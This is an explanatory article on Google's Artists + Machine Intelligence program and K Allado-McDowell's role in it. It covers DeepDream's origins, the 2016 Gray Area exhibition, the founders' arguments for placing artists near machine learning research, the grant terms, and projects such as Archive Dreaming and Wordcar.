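# K Allado-McDowell and Google's Artists + Machine Intelligence Program

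## How the program began at Google

Artists + Machine Intelligence (AMI) is a Google program that pays artists and scholars to work with machine learning and has put some of them in contact with the company's researchers. The program prefers the term "machine intelligence" for systems that learn from data, which means much the same as machine learning. K Allado-McDowell, a writer, artist and musician whom most sources before 2021 call Kenric McDowell, led it. Google says in *Supporting the future of art and technology* that it has supported more than fifty artists and researchers through AMI since 2016. The program's leaders thought artists would bring researchers a kind of criticism that engineers could not supply. But critics have seen company-funded art made with company tools as a form of advertising, and FAD Magazine, in its notice of the first show, asked whether a technology firm had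 anything to offer fine artists.

### From classifying pictures to making them

Google's *Gradient Canvas* traces AMI to DeepDream, a 2015 technique that alters an image to strengthen whatever patterns a trained neural network detects in it. It is easiest to understand as image classification run in reverse.

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units, and training on examples sets the strength of the connections between them. A picture enters the first layer as the colour values of its pixels. Each layer then computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) describes networks with 10 to 30 layers. Units in the first layers respond to edges and corners, units in the middle to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and units near the end to whole buildings or trees. The last layer produces a probability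 for each category the network can recognise. Miller, in *DeepDream*, gives the example of a picture that scores 99.99 percent for "dog" and almost nothing for cat, lion or car.

Training uses millions of pictures that people have already labelled, and gradually adjusts the network's connections until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down rules for what a dog looks like, so people can't look up why a trained network works. Mordvintsev and colleagues admitted that they understood "surprisingly little" about why.

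Alexander Mordvintsev was a software engineer in Google's Zurich office, on the team that keeps spam and pornography out of search results. He studied the inner layers of image networks under a company policy that let engineers spend up to a fifth of their time on other Google-related projects. According to Miller, he woke just after midnight on 18 May 2015 and sat down to write the code for an idea that had come to him. A team at Oxford had earlier tried to reconstruct a picture from the numbers in a network's inner layers, to find out how much of the picture was still there. Mordvintsev wanted instead to exaggerate what a layer had found in the picture. He kept the network's trained connections fixed and let the picture change, the reverse of what happens in training.

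The procedure is short enough that TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, a tutorial for programmers, fits it into a few dozen lines of code:

1. Choose a layer (or several) of a trained network.
2. Pass a picture through the network as far as that layer and take the average of the layer's activations.
3. Work out, for every pixel, how a small change in its value would raise or lower that average.
4. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and go back to step 2 with the new picture.

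In symbols, let $x_t$ be the picture after $t$ rounds and $L(x_t)$ the average activation of the chosen layer. Each round computes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t)}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\nabla_x L(x_t)$ is the gradient, the list of answers from step 3. Dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_t$ keeps the step size steady, and $\eta$ sets that size. The tutorial uses $\eta = 0.01$, with pixel values between −1 and 1, and runs a hundred rounds. The resulting patterns all have the same scale, so a fuller version repeats the process at five image sizes, each 30 percent larger than the last.

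Google's first published code, copied in Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, increased a slightly different quantity, the L2 norm of the activations (the square root of the sum of their squares). Each unit then influences the picture in proportion to its activation, so the patterns that the network already detects most strongly grow fastest. Mordvintsev described this as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it."

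Mordvintsev and colleagues explained the effect with a photograph of clouds. If one cloud looks faintly like a bird, the units that respond to birds activate slightly, and the update changes the cloud's pixels to increase that activation. The cloud now looks a bit more like a bird, so the same units respond more strongly on the next pass. After enough passes, the image contains a detailed bird that was not in the original photograph.

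DeepDream's images depend on which layer of the network is used and what the network was trained on. Early layers produce strokes and ornament, and later ones produce eyes, faces and whole animals. The dogs that made DeepDream famous appeared because the network's training images included 118 breeds of dog. When Mordvintsev fed in a picture of a cat, he got a creature with two sets of eyes on its head, another set on its haunches and canine features all over. A network trained on photographs of places produces buildings and landscapes instead.

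The work began as a way to check what a network had learned. In a related test, the engineers started from random noise and changed it until the network classified it as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached, probably because the training photographs had seldom shown a dumbbell without an arm. But the *Inceptionism* post ended with the question of whether neural networks could become a tool for artists, and the artistic use developed faster than the diagnostic one.

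Mordvintsev had posted his first images on an internal site, where Google staff shared them. In the summer one of them, known as "trippy squirrel", leaked onto Reddit. The *Inceptionism* post followed on 18 June 2015, and on 1 July the same three engineers released their code in *DeepDream*, which let anyone with some programming skill choose a picture, a layer and a number of rounds. *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence* (Tyka, 2016) names Memo Akten, Gene Kogan, Kyle McDonald and Samim Winiger among the artists who began using it immediately.

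That August, *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) introduced a second technique, style transfer, which redraws the content of one image, such as a photograph, in the visual style of another, such as a painting. It starts from noise and changes the pixels until the image produces the same response as the photograph in one of the neural network's higher layers, and the same correlations between filters as the painting across several layers.

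### The show at Gray Area

AMI launched publicly with an event on 26 and 27 February 2016 at the Gray Area Foundation for the Arts, a San Francisco nonprofit that works between art and technology and occupies an old cinema in the Mission District. Gray Area's Josette Melchor said the event took six months to prepare. Li reported that week, in *Google starts program to make machine generated artwork*, that the company was setting up a program to bring artists and engineers together, and that articles and more events would follow.

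The exhibition, "DeepDream: The Art of Neural Networks", had 29 works and was curated by Joshua To, who led design for virtual reality at Google. According to a Fast Company article by Kelsey Campbell-Dollaghan, which Gray Area reposted, To wanted to show DeepDream images large, well printed and properly lit because people had seen them only on phone or laptop screens. To also wanted visitors to learn something about the method. A placard under each work carried a symbol for the technique behind it: DeepDream, a fractal variant of it, style transfer, or class visualization, which is the dumbbell procedure used to make art. Mike Tyka generated violins, cellos and saxophones from a network's categories for musical instruments, then adjusted their colour and texture with style transfer. Ross Goodwin, a graduate student at New York University, used neural networks to generate the titles of Tyka's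 works.

Gray Area listed eleven contributors on its *DeepDream* event page. Five of them worked at Google, and a sixth, Mario Klingemann, held a machine learning residency at the Google Cultural Institute in Paris. The artists' program therefore began with a show largely by the company's own staff. This is understandable, since some of the people who understood the technique best in early 2016 were the engineers who had built it, but it makes the launch poor evidence of what outside artists could get from Google.

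About eight hundred people came on the Friday evening, according to Cade Metz's report for WIRED, which Gray Area republished as *Google's Artificial Brain Is Pumping Out Trippy—And Pricey—Art*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who worked on machine learning at Google, gave a speech. He showed a nearly five-hundred-year-old double portrait by Hans Holbein that includes a stretched skull, and argued that Holbein had almost certainly used mirrors or lenses to project the skull onto the canvas and then traced it. He used the example to argue that artists had always used the newest technology, and that neural networks were the next case. He made the argument at length in an essay, *Art in the Age of Machine Intelligence*.

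The works then went to auction, with all proceeds going to Gray Area. The highest price at Google's benefit was $8,000, for Akten's "GCHQ", a large print named after the British signals intelligence agency. Akten had made it by running a satellite view from Google Maps through Google's DeepDream code. Akten's text on the work, *All watched over by machines of loving grace* (memo.tv, 2015), attributes the progress of deep learning to investment by "the purveyors of mass surveillance", including internet companies that make their money from targeted advertising, as Google does.

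Accounts of the total differ. WIRED reported roughly $84,000, in a story it had updated with figures from Google. Akten gives $97,600, Fast Company reported almost $98,000, and Barry Threw of Gray Area said about $97,000 in an interview, *Art after Silicon Valley*. Gray Area received the money, so the higher figure of about $97,000 is probably right. A colleague of Threw's added that many visitors had never been to an art event before and several buyers had never collected art.

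Agüera y Arcas also used the evening to announce a collaboration called Artists and Machine Intelligence. In Gray Area's *DeepDream Art and Machine Learning Symposium 2016 recap*, he calls the show "the inaugural event of a collaboration that we are launching at Google". It would bring scientists and engineers together with artists and "thinkers", and he hoped it would continue for a long time.

Saturday's symposium was free and filled up in advance. It ran from ten until six, and its stated aim was to bring together neural network researchers and artists who write code. Gray Area's *Art and Machine Learning Symposium* names twelve speakers. Seven came from Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, including Tyka, Christopher Olah and Douglas Eck, who worked on music and machine learning. Leon Gatys came from Tübingen to represent work on style transfer. The artists included Goodwin and Refik Anadol,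 who both worked with AMI the following year. In *Art and Machine Learning Symposium*, Anadol recalled presenting his studio's recent projects to a stage full of people from Google.

### The June conference

AMI's next event, the Music, Art and Machine Intelligence conference, widened the program's subject to music. AMI held it in San Francisco with Magenta, a new Google project on generating music and art with machine learning. Monoskop's *Neural aesthetics* dates the conference to 1 June 2016. According to Magenta, artists and researchers came to show one another their work and try out ideas. The speakers included the Google researchers Samy Bengio and Agüera y Arcas, the artist Klingemann, and Rebecca Fiebrink, who came from outside the company. Fiebrink's software, Wekinator, lets musicians and artists train small models on their own examples instead of running a picture through a network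 that Google has already trained. The organisers put many of the lectures on YouTube.

From the start, AMI was one of several efforts in this field. Monoskop also lists Klingemann's Paris residency, which Google's Cultural Institute had opened in early 2015, and a three-day symposium on art and artificial intelligence at the School for Poetic Computation in New York in May 2016. Tyka, Fiebrink and Klingemann all spoke at the symposium. The same few people took part in most of these events, regardless of who funded them.

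### Who founded it, and when

Sources credit at least three people with founding or co-founding AMI. Google Research's *Blaise Aguera y Arcas* says Agüera y Arcas founded it, and Aspen Ideas' *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* lists it among the projects of the team he led. Daily.xyz's *Mike Tyka* describes Tyka as a co-founder. Tyka was an engineer with a background in biochemistry who also made metal and glass sculptures of protein molecules. The Southbank Centre's *K Allado-McDowell* and Long Now's *K Allado-McDowell* credit Allado-McDowell with establishing the program, and the Museum of Modern Art's magazine described them as "founder" when it published their essay *Play with AI* (2023). However, a Google post by Murray and McDowell (2021), *When artists and machine intelligence come together*, gives Allado-McDowell's title as "Program Co-Lead".

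These claims can all be true. Agüera y Arcas headed the research group and announced the program, Tyka helped to create DeepDream and made art with it, and Allado-McDowell ran the program that followed. Allado-McDowell is not listed among the exhibition's artists or the symposium's speakers, but organisers often go unlisted. Short biographies tend to come from their subjects, so they are weak evidence of who had the idea.

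The program's founding date is also uncertain. The Southbank Centre and Long Now give 2015, Google gives 2016, and none of them explains the difference. Reports from the time show that the program became public in February 2016.

Allado-McDowell trained in art rather than computer science. They took a master's degree in fine art from the International Center of Photography and Bard College in New York, and had worked for the agency R/GA, Nike, the film company Focus Features and the phone maker HTC before joining Google. In the 2017 interview *in conversation with Ben Vickers (Part 1)*, they told Vickers, a curator, that their work at Google before AMI was "speculative design prototyping and storytelling", which meant mocking up products that did not yet exist and creating stories about them. As head of AMI they found money, technical advice and collaborators for artists.

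That background suited the group that housed AMI. Allado-McDowell described it to Vickers as a group of about 250 people inside Google Research, unusual at the company for having its own full design team. The group helped ship features for Pixel phones and Google Photos, but much of its work was two to five years away from any product.

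## Why its leaders wanted artists near machine learning research

Agüera y Arcas made the first case for AMI in *Art in the Age of Machine Intelligence*, which served as the program's founding statement. He put the essay online in 2016, and the journal *Arts* reprinted it in September 2017. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Artists have long used the newest technology of their time. The Old Masters, for instance, used optics.
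2. People said photography could not be art, and they were wrong.
3. A camera already runs a program, so a photographer is a hybrid of person and machine.
4. Machine intelligence imitates the brain and not just the eye, so it will change far more than photography did.
5. Engineers at companies like Google are shaping it now, and they should work with artists while they do.

### Painters, photographers and programs

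His main example is again the stretched skull in Holbein's *The Ambassadors* (1533), which he had discussed in his Gray Area speech. The example draws on a broader theory that the painter David Hockney and the physicist Charles Falco proposed in 2001, that mirrors and lenses explain why European painting became so realistic so suddenly in the early Renaissance. In a footnote to *Art in the Age of Machine Intelligence*, Agüera y Arcas concedes that critics have attacked Hockney and Falco's methods, but writes that the basic point is "not in serious dispute".

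Hockney's theory that painters worked from projected images is disputed, at least for the early painters. Science News' *Reflections on Art* shows one piece of his evidence, a blurred patch in the table rug of a Lorenzo Lotto double portrait, which he took as a sign that Lotto had used a projection. Walter Liedtke, a curator at the Metropolitan Museum of Art, replied in Physics Today's *Debate over optics in early art is focus at OSA gathering* that a stretched canvas could have distorted the rug, and that the painter need not have worked from life. In the same article, David Stork, a critic of the theory, said pinpricks in Jan van Eyck's 1432 portrait of Cardinal Albergati show that van Eyck enlarged it with a proportional compass. Sara Schechner of Harvard doubted that anyone at the time had the necessary glass, mirrors and knowledge. In *Notes on the Hockney-Falco Thesis, and “Tim’s Vermeer”*,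 Hertzmann (2023) summarizes the art historians he has read as saying that the theory could be true in some cases and is more plausible for later artists, but that no primary evidence exists. Falco, on a University of Arizona page, says scholars broadly accept it for the period after 1500, which would include Holbein.

So Holbein is one of the safer examples. The argument holds even if he used a proportional compass, since that is also a technical aid. Agüera y Arcas overreaches, though, when he writes that these painters played with the same new optics that let Galileo discover the moons of Jupiter. Galileo saw the moons in 1610, 77 years after Holbein painted the skull.

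To illustrate the resistance to photography, Agüera y Arcas borrows a quotation from Benjamin's *Little History of Photography* (1931). According to Benjamin, in 1839 the newspaper *Leipziger Stadtanzeiger* attacked the daguerreotype, the new French process for fixing an image on a metal plate. It called even the wish to capture a mirror image blasphemous, since God had made man in his own image and no machine could capture that image.

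The quotation's origin is uncertain. Gunthert (2010), in *Archéologie de la « Petite histoire de la photographie »*, traced it to a book by the poet Max Dauthendey about his father, one of the first Germans to make daguerreotypes. Benjamin had taken it from that book without saying so. Dauthendey published the book in 1912, 73 years after the supposed article. Leuschner, in *Eine Etappe der Historisierung?*, describes the book as a piece of literature and suspects that Dauthendey gave his father opinions about photography that belonged to a later generation. The article may well have existed, but Agüera y Arcas's readers get the quotation at third hand.

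What painters did next is better evidence for his point. Many who had made a living painting miniature portraits moved into studio photography, and Hockney interprets cubism as a reply to the camera, an attempt to paint what photographs left out. Photography did become an art, but the failure of one complaint about one technology doesn't show that every later complaint will fail. Agüera y Arcas expected critics to accuse artists who used machine intelligence of cheating, or to dismiss their work as kitsch, but he did not discuss the people whose pictures a network learns from.

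That omission matters most in Agüera y Arcas's discussion of the camera. He relies on Vilém Flusser, a philosopher who wrote in 1983 that cameras have programs and are a kind of artificial intelligence. Someone has to grind the lens, set the frame, time the shutter and choose the chemistry of the film, and those choices limit what a photograph can look like. In a phone camera, the program is literally software, which removes noise, sharpens edges and fills in defective pixels with plausible colours, according to the taste of the engineers who wrote it. Agüera y Arcas calls these engineers unacknowledged collaborators and concludes that "Photographers are cyborgs."

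This argument works against the idea that a photograph is natural and a neural network's picture is artificial, but it is a weaker defence of generated art. A traditional camera records light from whatever is in front of it, and its program contains nobody else's photographs. A generative model's ability to draw comes from the pictures in its training set, most of them by people who had no say in their use. Before AMI launched, Clark (2015) predicted in *Why Deep Learning Will Lead To New, Troublesome Art* that such art "may draw the ire of rights holders", and imagined a raid on a gallery whose sculptures came from proprietary data. In 2024 the editors of the journal *October* still thought it worth asking artists whether generative AI differed from photography in degree or in kind.

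Agüera y Arcas himself thought the difference was large. He writes that AMI began with the question of what art becomes possible when people play with technology "analogous not only to the eye, but also to the brain", and he describes machine intelligence as the creation of "the very stuff of thought and mind". This was a bold claim to make in 2016 on the basis of DeepDream, and he admitted that the art of the day was only "a kind of neural daguerreotype". The forecast has held up well, but it is hard to reconcile with the reassurance he also draws from the history of photography. That history is reassuring if machine intelligence is another tool like the lens, but it is a poor guide to what happens next if machine intelligence is something much bigger.

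He concludes that Google needs a "feedback loop" because its engineers and researchers affect how the technology is built and used. He dismisses the technophobic humanist and the inhuman technologist as stereotypes, and says plenty of artists and engineers are eager to work together. He also cites the media theorists Sarah Kember and Joanna Zylinska, who argue that humans have always been cyborgs. Zylinska (2020) was less friendly to the art itself, and devoted a chapter of *AI and Art* to generative art as Candy Crush, the mobile game. The weak step in his argument is the choice of artists, since sociologists, lawyers and the people a system affects have at least as good a claim to a place in that loop. He also doesn't explain how an artist's objection would reach someone able to change a model.

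### Assumptions turned into numbers

While Agüera y Arcas mainly wanted people to stop fearing a new medium and start working on it, Allado-McDowell worried more about what engineers had already put into their models without noticing. In 2017 they told Vickers that neural networks "literally compress epistemologies into numbers". An epistemology is an account of what counts as knowledge. Before training starts, somebody has chosen the categories, examples and labels. The dumbbells with arms attached are a harmless result of such choices. Training converts the choices into connection strengths, and nobody can then recover them from the numbers.

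Their example of a harmful case was a network that predicts crime rates, and they noted that such networks already existed. They said the way its makers define crime in training can "reinforce or transform systemic bias". They didn't explain how, but a simple example with invented numbers can illustrate it.

Take two districts, North and South, with 300 offences a year each. The police have 30 patrols and send 20 to North and 10 to South. Each patrol records 1 percent of the offences in its district, which is three. The police therefore record 60 offences in North and 30 in South. In symbols, the number of recorded offences $r$ in a district is

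$$r = k \, p \, c$$

where $c$ is the number of offences that people commit there, $p$ the number of patrols and $k$ the share of offences that one patrol records. Since $c$ and $k$ are the same in both districts,

$$\frac{r_{\text{North}}}{r_{\text{South}}} = \frac{p_{\text{North}}}{p_{\text{South}}} = 2$$

If the training data define a crime as an offence in police records, the network learns that North has twice as much crime, when it has actually learned where the police were. If the police then assign patrols according to the prediction, North gets 20 patrols again, South gets 10, and next year's records come out the same. The network looks accurate every year, and nothing in its own data could reveal the mistake.

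If the training data instead defines a crime as an offence that residents report in a household survey, and everyone answers fully, each district shows 300 offences. The network then predicts equal rates, and each district gets 15 patrols, although the network and the training procedure haven't changed. The choice of offences matters in the same way. A data set that includes drug possession but leaves out unpaid wages will show crime on street corners and none in offices.

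The artist American Artist made the same point in *A Questionnaire on Art and Machine Learning* (Kuo and Lee, 2024) about predictive policing systems, which learn from past arrests and so have the biases of the officers who made those arrests. Artist's installation *My Blue Window* (2019), made for an exhibition at the Queens Museum in New York, includes a video that looks like footage from a police car in Brooklyn. Software directs the driver to places where it expects a crime. The car arrives, nothing happens, and the screen displays "Crime deterred." Artist objects that no outcome can count against such a system, because finding a crime is treated as a correct prediction and finding nothing is treated as successful prevention.

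This is a good example of the criticism Allado-McDowell had in mind, and it conveys the problem faster than the arithmetic does. It also shows that an artist can produce such criticism for a museum without working alongside a company's researchers. The crime example shows only that someone outside the engineering team should examine the assumptions, which a statistician could do. Allado-McDowell wanted artists in particular because they thought art could work with qualities that nobody has measured, and so reach insights that a purely quantitative process would miss. That is plausible, but they gave Vickers no example of an artist's insight changing a model.

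### Feedback before there is a product

Within Google, Allado-McDowell compared the artists' role to user feedback, the reactions designers collect when people try a product. Companies normally collect it late, when much of the design is fixed and the questions are narrow, such as whether people can find a button or finish a task. An artist who joins during research meets the technology before anyone has decided what it is for, and can respond to the whole idea. Allado-McDowell called this feedback "upstream of the product". They added that Google valued artistic uses for their own sake, and that a well-rounded research program should consider as many uses of a technology as possible.

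Allado-McDowell gave their most concrete example about six months later, in a second interview with Vickers, *KENRIC MCDOWELL*. Their group had worked with the artist Hito Steyerl, the philosopher Timothy Morton, the design theorist Benjamin Bratton and the artist Sheldon Brown on a new model of "the user". Technology companies usually design for a single person with a device. In the new model, a user could include a network of relations with other people, land, animals, plants and AI. The group drew design principles from this model. Allado-McDowell said the group was using them in its work with Google but named no product or feature that had changed as a result, so it is hard to tell how much influence the principles had.

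Vickers had also asked how AMI related to two older attempts to bring artists into industry. Experiments in Art and Technology paired artists with engineers, many of them from Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. In Britain, the Artist Placement Group, started by John Latham and Barbara Steveni, placed artists in companies and public bodies. Allado-McDowell thought both had started by assuming that creative and technical people belonged to separate cultures, and believed the present century needed more hybrid ways of thinking. But AMI described itself as bringing artists and engineers together, which assumes much the same division.

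They had interviewed A. Michael Noll, Kenneth Knowlton and Laurie Spiegel, who had all worked at Bell Labs but did not belong to the Experiments in Art and Technology camp. They concluded that nobody may see the value of an experiment in art and technology at the time, so a program has to trust the creative process. This view has some merit, since researchers say the same about basic science. It also makes a program like AMI very hard to judge, because a supporter can always answer a lack of results by asking for more time.

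### From villain to collaborator

Allado-McDowell thought most people had learned about AI from film and television. Stories need a conflict, and an artificial superintelligence, a machine with greater general intelligence than humans, "makes a great villain". Allado-McDowell wanted people to unlearn this image of AI. Agüera y Arcas had a similar complaint about the replicants and terminators of Philip K. Dick, Ridley Scott and James Cameron, and preferred feminist writers who describe people and technology as already entangled. Some dangers that make good films can also be real, and Agüera y Arcas noted that many people working on machine intelligence, apparently including him, had signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons.

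Allado-McDowell's alternative to the villain was a feature space, the many-dimensional space in which a neural network places similar items close together. They told Vickers that after spending a lot of time with AI art, they had begun to see gender and personal relationships this way too, with many dimensions instead of two categories or a line between them. They thought artists could let other people experience such a space through the senses, and that new language would follow. In the second interview, they extended the point to religion. Akten had observed that people talk about technology as though it were a single, all-seeing, judging god. Allado-McDowell and the writer Jason Louv suggested the bodhisattva instead, a figure in Buddhism who puts off nirvana until every sentient being has been freed. They thought designers who started from that image would build services to care for a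 whole network of beings rather than one isolated customer.

In 2017, Allado-McDowell gave a talk called "Creativity Beyond Human Creativity" at Sónar+D, the technology side of a Barcelona music festival. CLOT Magazine's *KENRIC MCDOWELL, bringing together humans & machines* reports the talk's main claim that AI systems are collaborators in the creative process and not merely tools. AMI's official description, which appeared on a 2018 And Leuven speaker page, included the same idea, describing collaboration between artists, engineers and "intelligent systems".

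The word "collaborator" fits these systems in one respect, since they produce images and sentences their users did not plan. But a DeepDream user set up every run, and the network had no aim of its own for the result. Vickers, who was sympathetic, told Dazed that AI as collaborator was "a better narrative to tell in this moment", but doubted that it was the long-term goal. Allado-McDowell didn't always present the machine as an equal. The notes to *Kenric McDowell "The Right Kind of AI"* (2018), a conversation on the Team Human podcast, describe Allado-McDowell's strategies for having human imagination lead technology, "rather than the other way around".

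By 2024 Allado-McDowell was less sure who was leading. In a reply to Kuo and Lee in *October*, they described a ceremony with psychoactive plants. In earlier ceremonies they had seen images unlike any art, but this time the images appeared in rectangular frames, with muted, earthy colours and the garbled lettering of early image generators. They had been spending "obsessive hours" with one such generator, Midjourney, and felt shocked and a little guilty. They concluded that a medium changes anyone who becomes fluent in it.

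Allado-McDowell's account describes one person's unusual state of mind, and long hours with any kind of picture might have a similar effect. They compared it to learning to use a brush, a typewriter or a car. In 2017 they had welcomed the way AI art altered their perception, but now they wrote that they were "concerned about this change in subjectivity" and that people would need stronger immunity to what they see. Agüera y Arcas had used much the same premise, that tools become part of the people who use them, as a reason not to be afraid.

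## What the program paid for and what the artists made

AMI's leaders wanted artists to work near Google's researchers, early enough to affect what the researchers built. But most of the people AMI funded were university faculty who received a gift of money, and the terms didn't include working with anyone at Google.

The program began working directly with a few artists in 2016 and giving AMI Research Awards to faculty in 2017. In 2019 it announced the AMI Grants, an open call that it ran with Google Arts & Culture, the company's arm for museums and online exhibitions. The Hungarian art site exindex published the call, which gives the terms of the grants. Google Research's *Artists + Machine Intelligence (AMI) Research Awards* gives the terms of the awards. According to UAL, the University of the Arts London, Google keeps no intellectual property from the awards.

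| | Direct collaborations | AMI Grants | AMI Research Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could get it | Artists whom AMI chose to work with | Artists already using machine learning, through an open call | Full-time faculty at degree-granting institutions |
| What they received | Money, technical advice and sometimes a Google engineer as partner | $10,000, a Google technologist as mentor and weekly meetings for up to five months | $20,000 (2024 terms), which Google gave to the university |
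| What Google expected | A finished project; no standard terms are known | A work delivered to agreed milestones, and the right to show it and its making online | The proposed research, with no claim on the results |

### How "Archive Dreaming" works

Allado-McDowell told Vickers that AMI had completed three projects with artists in 2017. The best documented is "Archive Dreaming", which the Turkish artist Refik Anadol made for SALT, a cultural institution in Istanbul with 1.7 million digitised documents. SALT had commissioned the piece before Anadol became a resident at AMI, according to Media Architecture Awards' *Archive Dreaming*. He worked closely there with Mike Tyka, the Google engineer who had helped create DeepDream.

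*Archive Dreaming*, an article on CreativeApplications.Net, a site for artists who work with technology, explains the method. The team first ran every image in the archive through a general-purpose image-recognition network. They kept the activations from a layer or two before the end, rather than the network's final answer. These activations describe what is in a picture before the network sorts it into a category. This makes sense for an archive like SALT's, because a network trained to recognise things like dogs and lorries is unlikely to have a category for an Ottoman bank ledger. The process gave each image a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding.

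An embedding works like a position. Two numbers fix a point on a map and three fix a point in a room. Nobody can picture a space with 1,024 dimensions, but distance can work the same way there. For two images with embeddings $a$ and $b$, the ordinary distance is

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{1024} (a_k - b_k)^2}$$

Suppose there were only three features: handwriting, ruled lines and faces. In this invented example, one ledger page scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.0), a second ledger page (0.8, 0.9, 0.1) and a portrait photograph (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). The two ledger pages are 0.17 apart, while the first page and the portrait are 1.39 apart. Real features seldom have such clear names, but similar images still end up close together. Allado-McDowell hoped artists would let people experience this feature space through the senses.

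Visitors can't move through 1,024 dimensions, so the team used an algorithm called t-SNE to lay the images out in two or three. For every pair of images $i$ and $j$, t-SNE turns their distance in feature space into a closeness score $p_{ij}$, which is high for near neighbours and almost zero for everything else. It computes a similar score $q_{ij}$ from their positions on the map, then moves the points to make this sum as small as possible:

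$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Two images that are close in feature space but far apart on the map have a large $p$ and a small $q$, and add a lot to $C$. Two images that have little in common add almost nothing directly, wherever they land. Neighbours on the finished map are therefore similar, but the distance between two far-apart clusters is a much weaker guide to how similar they are. The studio also experimented with t-SNE's perplexity setting, which controls roughly how many neighbours count for each image.

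No graphics card could hold all 1.7 million pictures at once at a useful resolution, so David Gann, a graphics programmer, shrank each image to 32 by 32 pixels and packed the thumbnails into a couple of thousand larger sheets. As a visitor moved through the cloud of images, the software loaded only the nearby ones in high resolution, which kept the display running at 60 frames a second.

The cloud filled a circular room six metres wide, which visitors entered through a mirrored corridor. Mirrored panels covered the walls from floor to ceiling, and four projectors lit the room. Visitors navigated the cloud with a touchscreen. Daily Sabah's *At SALT Galata, a Turkish artist imagines how archives dream* (2017) describes Anadol going through the documents as if shuffling a pack of cards.

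When nobody was using the touchscreen, the room showed documents that don't exist. These came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives either a real image $x$ from the archive or one of the generator's, and estimates the probability that it is real. In the standard form, training looks for

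$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator's connections to increase this quantity, so that it gives real documents a probability near 1 and fakes a probability near 0. It adjusts the generator's connections to reduce the quantity, so that the discriminator scores its fakes as real. Both start out bad at their tasks. As the discriminator gets better at detecting crude fakes, the generator's images must look more like real documents. After training, the team could feed the generator new random numbers and get a new image each time.

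In VICE's *1.7 Million Documents Become an Explorable ‘Library of Babel’*, Anadol said he wanted to reframe memory, history and culture through machine intelligence. The article describes the invented images as documents from an alternate history. That is generous, since a generator trained on pictures of pages learns how pages look but nothing about their content. The map likewise places documents by appearance, so two letters about the same loan could be far apart if one was typed and the other handwritten. A historian would still need the catalogue, though the map might well reveal a resemblance that no cataloguer had recorded.

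"Archive Dreaming" is the strongest example in AMI's record of an artist and a Google engineer making something together. GANs were then less than three years old, and Anadol would probably have struggled to train one on this archive without someone like Tyka. The project is weaker evidence for the idea that artists would influence research. Allado-McDowell told Vickers that, to their knowledge, no museum archive had become generative in this way before, but they didn't mention any effect on Google's own work.

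### "Wordcar" and the Harold Cohen catalogue

Ross Goodwin had been a political speechwriter before he started writing poetry with neural networks. In early 2017 he set out to write with a car, driving from New York to New Orleans in a Cadillac fitted with a surveillance camera. AMI gave him money, technical advice and professional development. Allado-McDowell went along and wrote about the trip in *AI Poetry Hits the Road* (2017), still under the name Kenric McDowell.

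The camera sat on the boot and took a picture every twenty seconds. An image-recognition network described the picture in a sentence, and a second network continued from that sentence. The second network was an LSTM, a type that can work through text one character at a time while keeping a running record of what came before. Given the characters so far, it computes a probability for each possible next one,

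$$P(c_{t+1} \mid c_1, \ldots, c_t)$$

then picks a likely character, adds it to the text and repeats. Its training text was nearly 200 hand-picked books. In Art Series Hotels' *Q&A with Ross Goodwin*, Goodwin lists the other inputs: a GPS unit with a database of place names, the laptop's clock and a microphone that recorded conversation in the car. A thermal printer produced the narration as they drove, and by New Orleans it filled eleven long scrolls.

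The trip produced about 200,000 words, some of which became Goodwin's book *1 the Road*. Allado-McDowell admitted that the writing was closer to Dada than to the novelist Richard Brautigan, but was more interested in which places came up. The place names came from Foursquare, a company that keeps listings of businesses, so petrol stations and fast-food restaurants kept appearing in the text, more prominently than bridges, rivers and parks. The travellers began talking about food deserts, where fresh food is hard to buy, and about the distribution networks that keep them that way.

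Allado-McDowell had similarly argued about crime data that a system reproduces whatever its makers chose to count. A different list of places would have produced a different picture of America from the same road. But the criticism was of Foursquare's data and roadside food, which Google's researchers could have done little to change.

AMI's third project of 2017, which involved no engineering, was to fund the catalogue of a Harold Cohen retrospective at the University of California, San Diego. Cohen was a painter who in the 1970s had developed AARON, a program that drew and painted on its own. AARON followed rules that Cohen wrote, whereas DeepDream relies on a network trained on examples. Allado-McDowell saw Cohen as a link between AMI and the art-and-technology programs of the 1960s. Funding a catalogue is ordinary arts patronage, and this may have been AMI's least risky project that year.

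### Six artists, $10,000 each

Google announced the AMI Grants at its developer conference in May 2019. The grants would provide mentorship, money and access to core research, according to Henry's *How artists use AI and AR* (2019). Any artist working with machine learning could apply, and Google particularly encouraged emerging artists and those from underrepresented groups. Google planned to start in September, but the residencies ran from January to May 2020, according to its *Artists + Machine Intelligence Grants* (2021). The company published the results in April 2021.

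Four of the six artists worked with sound, language or film from outside the usual training sets:

- Allison Parrish, a poet and programmer, built the Nonsense Laboratory, a set of online tools for respelling and mangling words by their sound.
- Anna Ridler used surviving fragments of early cinema to try to recreate lost films in "Let Me Dream Again", which plays for a month without repeating.
- Paola Torres Núñez del Prado made an album of Spanish-language poetry with a system that imitates the voice of the late Peruvian poet J. E. Eielson. It draws on quipus, the knotted cords that people in the Andes used to keep records.
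- Budhaditya Chattopadhyay connected 51 temple bells that respond to visitors in "Dhvāni".

The other two, Alex Fefegha and Martine Syms, ran into harder questions about where training data comes from.

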